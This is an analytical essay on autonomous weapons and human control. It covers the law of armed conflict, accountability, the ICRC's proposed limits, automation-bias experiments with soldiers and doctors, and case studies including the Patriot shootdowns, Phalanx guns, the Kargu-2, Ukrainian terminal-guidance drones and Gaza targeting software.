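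Sensor-fused munitions are a harder test, because usually no one supervises them. A shell releases a few smaller munitions above a group of vehicles, and each scans the ground as it falls and fires if it finds something that fits its target profile. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions does not ban some of these weapons, provided they meet conditions including that they have fewer than ten submunitions and that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The negotiators counted the ability to find a target in a munition's favour, since the alternative was to scatter explosives over the whole area. The United States adds the example of anti-tank mines, which soldiers may lawfully lay without knowing which tank will set them off.

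These examples are strong evidence that existing law contains no general duty for a person to approve each engagement, but they do not show that the law permits every autonomous weapon whose commander considered its use beforehand. Close-in guns and sensor-fused munitions work for short periods against objects that differ sharply from civilian ones, so a user can foresee almost everything that might trigger them.

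Suppose a drone spends six hours searching a district for military lorries. If 20 civilian lorries an hour drive through and the software mistakes one in every hundred for a military one, the drone will examine 120 civilian lorries, and the chance that it mistakes at least one is about 70 percent. In a ten-minute search it would examine about three, and the chance would be about 3 percent. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. The commander could reduce the danger by shortening the search or by having a person check each lorry, and the law does not always prescribe one or the other.

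The law can require human approval in a particular attack without requiring it in general. Attackers must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so the ICRC argues that they may have to use one that lets a person intervene if this would spare civilians. The United States argues from the same duty that using a reliable autonomous function might itself be a precaution, for instance if the alternative is a minefield or an artillery barrage. Both arguments are sound, so whether the law requires human approval in a given attack depends on which available method would harm fewer civilians.

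### The accountability gap

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys an ambulance. The commander did not know the ambulance would be there, the programmers had never heard of the town, and the weapon had passed its tests. Serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, or *mens rea*, and a machine has none. *Warfare* (2026) describes the worry that criminal law can therefore no longer encourage responsible use.

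*Warfare* also replies that a person chose to use the weapon and is a better candidate for blame than the tool. Jensen argues that "those who plan or decide" includes the commanders who send such weapons into battle, and would extend responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve them. *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes modelling human control on the existing doctrine of commanders' liability. The fit is imperfect because that doctrine normally makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime.

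Having people in the loop does not guarantee criminal accountability. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members, but none faced criminal charges, because its investigators found that nobody had known the building was a hospital. Much of the accountability gap therefore comes from the way criminal law treats honest mistakes. The law professor Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, recommends administrative inquiries and sanctions for autonomous weapons, because these do not require proof of criminal intent.

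Autonomy could still widen the gap, because the less anyone knows about a particular target, the more easily each person involved can plead an honest mistake. The GGE's December 2025 draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and called for a responsible chain of human command. To put this into practice, armed forces could name one person who answers for each activation and its limits, and keep the weapon's logs, which the United States has suggested would help investigators. None of this requires a person to approve every engagement, although approval would also identify someone responsible for each strike.

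### Dignity and the Martens clause

Some opponents would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons made no mistakes and someone was always held responsible for their use. The ICRC describes the ethical problem as "effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines". On this view, anyone who kills a person should recognise the victim as a human being and have a reason for killing them, and a sensor that matches a heat pattern does neither. In *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller describes a more demanding version, in which the decision to kill requires a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice.

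Heller rejects such arguments, and ordinary warfare makes them hard to sustain. Jensen cites the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a target through cloud without ever seeing it. Artillery gunners do not recognise the soldiers they fire on as individuals either. And if a machine did kill fewer bystanders, the people it spared would have good reason to prefer it.

The pilot still differs from a drone looking for anyone with a rifle, because somebody had a reason to hit that particular place before the pilot took off. In a 2018 ethics report, the ICRC called for a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between the user's intent and the eventual consequences. Bombing a known position can meet that standard, but the drone probably cannot. This is the best moral argument for requiring approval when the targets are people, though it does not apply to a gun that shoots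 down missiles. However, an operator who barely looks at the victim has not recognised them as a person.

Campaigners sometimes ground this moral objection in existing law by citing the Martens clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it in 1899. Under the version in *Additional Protocol I*, custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers. Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons may therefore already be unlawful if the public finds killing by machine abhorrent.

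The main difficulty is that the clause is meant to fill gaps in treaties, and treaties already regulate attacks with any weapon. There is also no agreed way to measure public conscience. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki argues that the clause favours autonomous weapons if they would limit harm to civilians, because its purpose is to protect people. The ICRC excluded the clause, along with accountability and ethics, from the scope of its position paper. The clause gives states a respectable reason to negotiate, but it is too vague to determine whether they should require approval, supervision or limits on where a weapon may operate.

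### The case against a fixed approval rule

Supporters of autonomous weapons say the weapons could be more humane than people, causing less harm to civilians and less suffering overall (Shany 2025, *Programmed to Obey*). *Warfare* points out that machines do not feel fear. It also cites research suggesting that up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person, a loyalty that would not affect a machine's log.

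Fear matters most when someone has to shoot quickly. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching car will stop may die, but a robot can take that risk. In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), the United States similarly suggested to the GGE that autonomy could reduce the need for immediate fire in self-defence. Hurried human decisions have a poor record. Quéguiner reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, assessments of likely civilian harm worked fairly well for targets chosen in advance. There was too little time to assess targets that appeared suddenly, and the bombing of these was often disproportionate.

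These are good reasons to use software, but weaker arguments against human approval. Bo (2025), in the Harvard National Security Journal, rejects the "humans vs. AWS" narrative, and armed forces do not have to choose between the two. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, four of which are civilian. A reviewer rejects two of those four and, by mistake, five lawful ones. Wrongful strikes fall from four to two, and lawful strikes fall from 96 to 91. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the software's proposals may block some lawful strikes, but cannot add a wrongful one to the list.

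A fixed rule requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths in some cases. Approval may cause a delay during which civilians walk into the area. Engineers may let the software propose more doubtful targets because they expect the reviewer to catch them. An army that loses its radio link might also use unguided shells instead.

An approval rule could lead to deaths in defence. A ship's officer with 12 seconds to identify a missile may hesitate, and the crew could be killed because of a safeguard that protects almost nobody, since a missile has no one aboard. The rule would need an exception for such cases. A general exception for "defence" would be too wide, because governments describe most of their attacks as defensive. One limited to incoming missiles, rockets and shells would be much harder to abuse.

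The American government drew a broader conclusion in its 2024 submission to the United Nations, which started from the position that the law of war already provides the framework of prohibitions and regulations, so states should spell out how it applies. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon manually, and that human control was a means of following the law rather than an end in itself. His argument is a persuasive reply to anyone who thinks control is always good, but it does not show that existing law is clear enough, and the dispute over when an attack begins suggests that it is not. The ICRC accepts that proper legal reviews of new weapons should already lead to many of the limits it wants, but says that states disagree about what the law implies and that a treaty would give them a common answer.

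### Why the ICRC would ban weapons that target people

In its position paper, the ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people directly. It also calls for a ban on those whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would probably include many that keep learning after activation. An ICRC official stressed in August that the organization does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

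The legal case for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's status can change within seconds. A tank remains a military object from one hour to the next, but a soldier who is a lawful target may be wounded or surrender before the weapon arrives. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like someone about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk. Civilians are even harder to classify, because their protection can depend on motive, which no target profile can capture. Someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps their protection, while someone who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as they are taking part in the fighting.

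A swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender might also kill everyone it attacks, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In its August 2026 working paper for the GGE, which proposed wording for the ban, the ICRC added that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

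For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC would accept restrictions:

- Targets would have to be military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- There would be limits on duration, area and the number of engagements.
- Users could operate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- A person would have to be able to supervise and switch off the weapon as far as feasible, and otherwise it would need a way to destroy or disable itself.

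The restriction on targets would rule out some lawful attacks. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers to the front, but it may be carrying families an hour later. The ICRC would bar autonomous weapons from attacking the bus at any time. This would make the weapons much less useful against armed groups that travel in ordinary pick-up trucks, but attacks on such vehicles are also the most likely to be mistaken.

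The line between people and objects is easier to defend on legal grounds than on moral ones. A tank has a crew, and a machine that destroys the tank kills them without anyone having considered them. If dignity requires a human decision before a machine kills a rifleman, it presumably also requires one before a machine kills the tank's driver. The ICRC can answer that a tank is easier to recognise than a rifleman and less likely to become protected before the strike. But that argument concerns error rates, and it would weaken if software became good at recognising surrender. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of violations. That is a good reason for a new rule, but it does not show that every such weapon is unlawful today.

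The campaign for this ban continued after the review conference. On 3 December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law and policy blog, urged states to revisit the ban. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon is not autonomous if a person must choose each target, so a ban on autonomous attacks against people is in practice a human-in-the-loop rule for those attacks. For attacks on objects, the ICRC asks for a human on the loop where feasible, along with strict limits on what the weapon may hit, where and for how long.

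## Experiments on people who approve or supervise machines

The ICRC wants people to approve some attacks and supervise others. In either role, they protect civilians only by noticing when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested how well people do this in simulated cockpits, with medical scans and, more recently, in mock targeting exercises with soldiers.

### How people miss a machine's mistakes

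*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. An error of commission means acting on wrong advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a tractor because the software has labelled it a rocket launcher. An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a supervisor lets an automatic gun fire at a friendly helicopter because no alarm sounded.

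Complacency builds up more slowly. When a machine is right day after day, its users see little reason to check it, so they do so less often and more quickly. Better software can therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

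Attention also fades when there is little to do. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour, even though no machine was advising them.

Errors of commission are the main threat to approval, because an approver always has a recommendation to respond to. A supervisor may have to act without a prompt after hours in which nothing went wrong, so the main threats to supervision are errors of omission and fading attention. Complacency threatens both. A complacent approver who keeps clicking "approve" gives no more protection than a sleeping supervisor, whereas a tired approver who stops answering only delays the attack.

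In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. The students without the aid did better. Those with it missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its wrong prompts even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

The engineer Mary Cummings later suggested that people may also defer to a machine to protect themselves from guilt, which she called "moral buffering". In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this as a way for an operator who follows the software to share the blame for a disaster with the system and with whoever authorised its use.

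### Soldiers do not always defer

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used features such as wing and tail shape to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

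Respondents changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent around the middle of the range and 16 percent among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners in other fields. But switching suggests bias only if the person had good reason to keep their first answer. Taking advice was often reasonable, because the average respondent had identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than chance.

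Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier civilian respondents, who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, which people could answer by looking carefully at the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and civilians in 9 percent. These figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians.

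Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference, but that figure is probably too high. The number of trials is close to what the researchers would get by counting every easy round with an AI adviser. In many of those rounds, the adviser must have agreed with someone who was already right and had nothing to change.

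Better evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare*, a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, a Haifa law lecturer and one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias.

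This is good evidence that soldiers do not approve whatever a computer recommends. It is weaker evidence that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones, because the researchers compared two sources of advice rather than right and wrong advice. Someone who approved 70 percent of the strikes recommended by human officers and 60 percent of those recommended by software would count as averse to the software, but could still have approved every mistaken strike it recommended.

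Distrusting a machine can also lead to worse decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76 percent, and those without it scored 74 percent. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it evidently ignored much of its good advice. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which medical students with a model outperformed both unaided students and the model alone. A person working with a machine can therefore do better than either alone, but not reliably.

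### Deference when checking is hard

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference than the military studies did. In their first experiment, 135 participants were reminded that mistakes could kill children, then took part in a simulated drone campaign. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall how it had been marked. A humanlike robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

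Participants' first answers were right 72 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58 percent of their answers, and their accuracy fell to 54 percent. Reversing the same share at random would have lowered it to about 46 percent, so they kept some ability to tell when the robot was wrong, though not much. They were less likely to reverse a judgement that the image showed civilians than one that it showed enemies, which is safer than the opposite pattern.

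Dobos and colleagues found almost the opposite in a study of 81 Australian trainee officers. The trainees watched short films as if through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching their own troops. Some films had no labels, and others had labels, either right or wrong, like those produced by object-recognition software. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly.

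In one set of films, the trainees did much worse when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, shooting people they should have spared. Correct labels did not noticeably help. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them, and the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

The two experiments differed in several ways, but the most likely explanation for their results is that the Australian trainees could see the stranger for themselves, while participants in the drone simulation could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more when a machine's output is harder to verify.

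Expertise does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another medical review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

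An operator looking at clear video of a tank is in much the same position as the Australian trainees. An analyst reviewing a name that software has picked out of phone records is closer to the participants in the drone simulation, because examining the screen more carefully will not show whether the person is a fighter. Human approval is therefore likely to protect people least when software has done most of the identification.

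### Testing the remedies

Kahn and colleagues note that a GGE draft from May 2025 asked states to mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". One possible remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. This is not sufficient, because the participants in the drone simulation did it and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. It may still help, but Holbrook and colleagues could not show whether it did, because they had no comparison group that saw the robot's opinion first. It would also create a record of the first judgement, so if a reviewer judged a target to be civilian and then approved the strike, the system could require a second person to review the decision.

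In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard compared several ways to keep people from relying too much on AI advice, using an everyday task rather than a military one. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did, but people liked them less. A delay is useful only if the reviewer has something to examine in the meantime, and a ship's crew with 12 seconds to stop a missile has no time to wait.

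The West Point results suggest that training may help, but they do not isolate its effect. The cadets started out better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the civilians, and they knew more about AI. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for both differences, but people who choose a military academy may also differ from other students in ways that surveys do not measure. A stronger test would assign cadets at random to different courses and then give them all the same misleading software.

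Telling people how reliable a system is seems to help some of them. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the adviser, human or AI, was well tested, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in training. For civilians the two rates were almost the same. A display can also show uncertainty. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, designed one for doctors that combines a language model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. In a targeting system, such colours would direct attention to doubtful targets, but they might make people more likely to miss errors the software makes with high confidence, because those would appear in a reassuring green.

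Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between human and machine advice and, according to the abstract, encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But closing the gap means approving relatively more of the strikes the software recommends, which is an improvement only if those strikes are sound. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors given a misleading answer by a model did no better after seeing its reasoning. A fluent explanation can be as wrong as the answer it supports, which is another reason to show the reviewer the original image or message.

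Showing people the case against a strike may also help. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months, then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer, about 48 percent with either kind of adviser. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

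The experiment had no group that answered the question three times without advice, so some of the cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But the second shift suggests that many were responding to whichever consideration they had heard last. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values together. A targeting display could show the evidence that a building is a command post beside the evidence that families live there.

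### What differs in combat

In many of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than any army would knowingly tolerate. The robot in the drone simulation gave random opinions, and the aircraft experiments also included randomly chosen wrong advice. A reviewer who sees one error in fifty recommendations gets much less practice at spotting errors and has more reason to relax. The sessions were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it doesn't show how an operator would perform in the tenth hour of a night shift.

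The stakes were also low. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course mark, and no lives depended on their answers. People in combat may be frightened, exhausted or angry about the death of a friend, and the enemy may be trying to deceive their sensors. People in combat also work under orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, bad decisions can follow even if no individual is biased.

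It is unclear whether these differences make laboratory results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Real responsibility may make people more careful. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who did not, so there was no sign of wholesale copying. But doctors rarely face an opponent who is attacking them, so this result may not apply to combat.

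Surveys of officers' views are not a good substitute for experiments. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, some human control and international oversight. These preferences do not predict how many mistakes the same officers would catch with a queue of targets waiting.

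The larger gap is in research on supervision. In all the military experiments, people judged a case that the experimenters had put in front of them, which resembles approval. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure errors of omission for this reason. In a direct test of supervision, trained crews would watch a simulated air-defence system for a full shift in which it wrongly engaged one or two aircraft, and the experimenters would record how often the crews stopped it in time. Until someone runs such tests on military crews, the case against relying on supervisors rests mainly on the discouraging results of older research on monitoring.

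### How many mistakes get through

Suppose software recommends 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30 percent of the wrong ones and approves everything else. The reviewer stops three mistaken attacks, and seven go ahead. If time pressure halves the catch rate to 15 percent, 8.5 go ahead on average. The reviewer would have to catch 90 percent of the wrong targets to let only one mistaken attack through.

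A second reviewer with the same 30 percent catch rate would reduce the seven missed mistakes to 4.9, but only if the two reviewers erred independently. They probably would not, because both would see the same misleading picture. Better software might help more. If it were wrong in 5 percent of cases instead of 10, the original reviewer would miss 3.5 mistakes. Even if the reviewer became complacent and caught only 10 percent, 4.5 would get through, still fewer than seven.

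The pace of attacks can matter more than the error rate. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. Suppose the traditional process also produced 20 mistaken attacks a year, while 7 percent of the AI system's recommendations were wrong even after human review. Attacking all 50 recommended targets each day would then mean 3.5 mistaken attacks a day, or nearly 1,300 a year. Reviewing 50 targets for ten minutes each would take one person more than eight hours a day, so to keep up the pace, an army would have to hire more reviewers or spend less time on each target.

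## Weapons and targeting systems in use

People using these systems in war face the stakes, fatigue and deception that were missing from the experiments, but wars have no control group and seldom leave a full public record. The same questions apply to each system in service: what role the person had, what they could see, how much time they had, what happened, and how good the evidence is.

| System | Person's role | Time to decide | Evidence |
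|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, Iraq, 2003 | Overseeing a largely automatic system | About a minute in one case | Official inquiries |
| Naval close-in guns | Switching the gun to automatic, then supervising | Seconds | Accident investigations |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | A short passage in a UN report, and the maker's denial |
| Guided drones, Ukraine | Choosing the target before the link fails | Seconds to minutes | Accounts from makers and soldiers |
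| Targeting software, Gaza | Approving people whom software had marked | Reportedly about 20 seconds | Anonymous officers, and the army's denial |
| Maven, Iran, 2026 | Approving targets at a headquarters | Not public | Leaks and a UN inquiry |

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq it was used mainly to stop ballistic missiles, but crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. On the night of 22 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

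The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the battery's crew saw a radar symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent the coded radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

Several safeguards had failed before that minute began. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and little idea what else was in the air. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered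 types from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land.

If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice with false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A person launched the missile, so a human had formally approved the attack, but the crew had little to go on except the system's own classification and the lack of a signal from the aircraft's broken transponder.

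On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, *Patriot missile*, 2004). This time the system had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode and launched its missiles when the crew obeyed an order to ready the launchers, though nobody had meant to fire.

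The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged the Patriot a substantial success as a missile defence. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the missiles did any damage. The problem was that engineers had designed a largely automatic procedure for heavy missile attacks, but crews used it while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

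With odds like that, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms relative to real ones. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time. The actual record was a little better. Two of the eleven engagements that the panel's summary describes were against friendly aircraft.

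The panel recommended giving operators more control by changing the software, displays and training. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed the identification system, whose failings had shown up in many exercises. CNAS (2017) likewise attributed the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

The evidence for this case is better than for any later one, because the British inquiry had the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. But the published summaries don't show how often a Patriot crew saw a false label on a friendly aircraft and held fire.

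### Guns that fire before anyone can answer

The case for letting a weapon fire without human approval is strongest on warships. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun used by many navies, is a ship's last defence against an incoming missile. On 30 January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used one against a Houthi missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in a little over five seconds.

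Failing to fire a defensive weapon can be fatal. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx defensive gun was on standby and never fired.

Accidents involving the Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, have been few and mostly minor. In February 1991 the Phalanx on USS Jarrett, working automatically, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse a missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri. In June 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

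The worst mistake of this kind happened with a person in the loop. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain had several minutes to decide and gave the order himself. According to the Navy's inquiry, the ship's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the sailors who were supposed to check this data were under stress and reported that the plane was descending towards them.

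These cases support a narrow exception for close-in defence, with conditions on where and when a crew may switch a system to automatic mode. The Phalanx engages objects that move like missiles within a few kilometres of the ship. The Patriot reached much further into crowded airspace, where a similar procedure was far more dangerous.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives on its target. In March 2021, the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that the Tripoli government's forces had used such weapons a year earlier against retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel called them lethal autonomous weapon systems and wrote that they "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

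The panel did not say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone, although newspapers soon reported the first such killing. Its report did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 or show that a particular drone had chosen its own target. The phrase "programmed to attack" may describe what the drone could do rather than what it did that day. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised autonomous functions, but its chief executive then said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button.

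No public evidence shows whether a pilot or the drone itself selected the target. The wreckage of a Kargu-2 proves that somebody used one, but a drone that a pilot steered into a lorry leaves much the same debris as one that found the lorry on its own. An investigator would need the drone's memory or the operator's recording to tell them apart. The case is therefore weak evidence about how autonomous weapons behave, but much better evidence that outsiders may be unable to tell after an attack whether anyone approved it.

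### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

Small attack drones in Ukraine usually depend on a pilot who watches live video and steers by radio. The link is weakest near the target, because jammers protect vehicles and trenches, and because hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends. Many drones therefore fail in the last few hundred metres.

Terminal guidance is meant to let a drone complete its attack after the video link to the pilot fails. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone stores what the marked object looks like and steers to keep it in the centre of the picture. In a 2025 study for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20 percent for piloted drones and about 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous guidance.

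If those figures are roughly right, an army would need about 500 ordinary drones to hit 75 targets, but only 100 guided ones. It would also need fewer pilots, who take time to train and are themselves targets. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion said it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. The success rates come largely from people who make or use the drones, and conditions at the front change quickly, but even a much smaller improvement would give an army a strong reason to use guided drones.

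In most of these attacks a person is still in the loop, because the pilot sees the target in its surroundings and chooses it. Once the drone takes over, the pilot can no longer call it off, and how much that matters depends on how far it is from the target at that point. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in 72. A lorry may pass behind a house in 18 seconds, while in 72 seconds soldiers may climb out of a vehicle with their hands up, or the software may lose the lorry in smoke and lock on to another one. Limiting the distance at which the drone may take over would preserve most of the meaning of the pilot's approval.

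In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said that its Scout drone had found and attacked targets without a person choosing them, though only on a small scale. The main evidence for this is the company's own statement, just as the main evidence that the Kargu-2 has not done so is its maker's statement.

Other units get around jamming with drones that unroll a thin optical fibre behind them. The cable carries the picture and the pilot's commands until impact, and no jammer can block it. It makes the drone more expensive, limits its range and can snag or break. But both Russia and Ukraine have used such drones in large numbers, so jamming does not force an army to give up human control.

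### Targeting software in Gaza

In Gaza, the person approving a strike often sat in an office and used a decision-support system. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described one such system, Lavender, in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored the people of Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspects.

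One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The officers said the army knew from a sample check that about one marking in ten was wrong. They also said bombs sometimes hit a house after the target had left, because nobody had checked again.

At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour working days. At 20 minutes each, the review would take more than six years. If a tenth of the markings were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking that each target was male would have removed only the women among them.

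The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that attacking it would be lawful.

The dispute is partly about words. The officers who used a database that ranks people by suspicion might say it "identifies" people, while the army's spokesman might not. The dispute is also about fact, since the two sides cannot both be right about how carefully analysts checked. The accounts of six officers with direct knowledge broadly agree and deserve serious weight. But these officers chose to speak and may have worked in the units with the worst practice, and nobody outside the army has seen the logs that would show how long reviews took.

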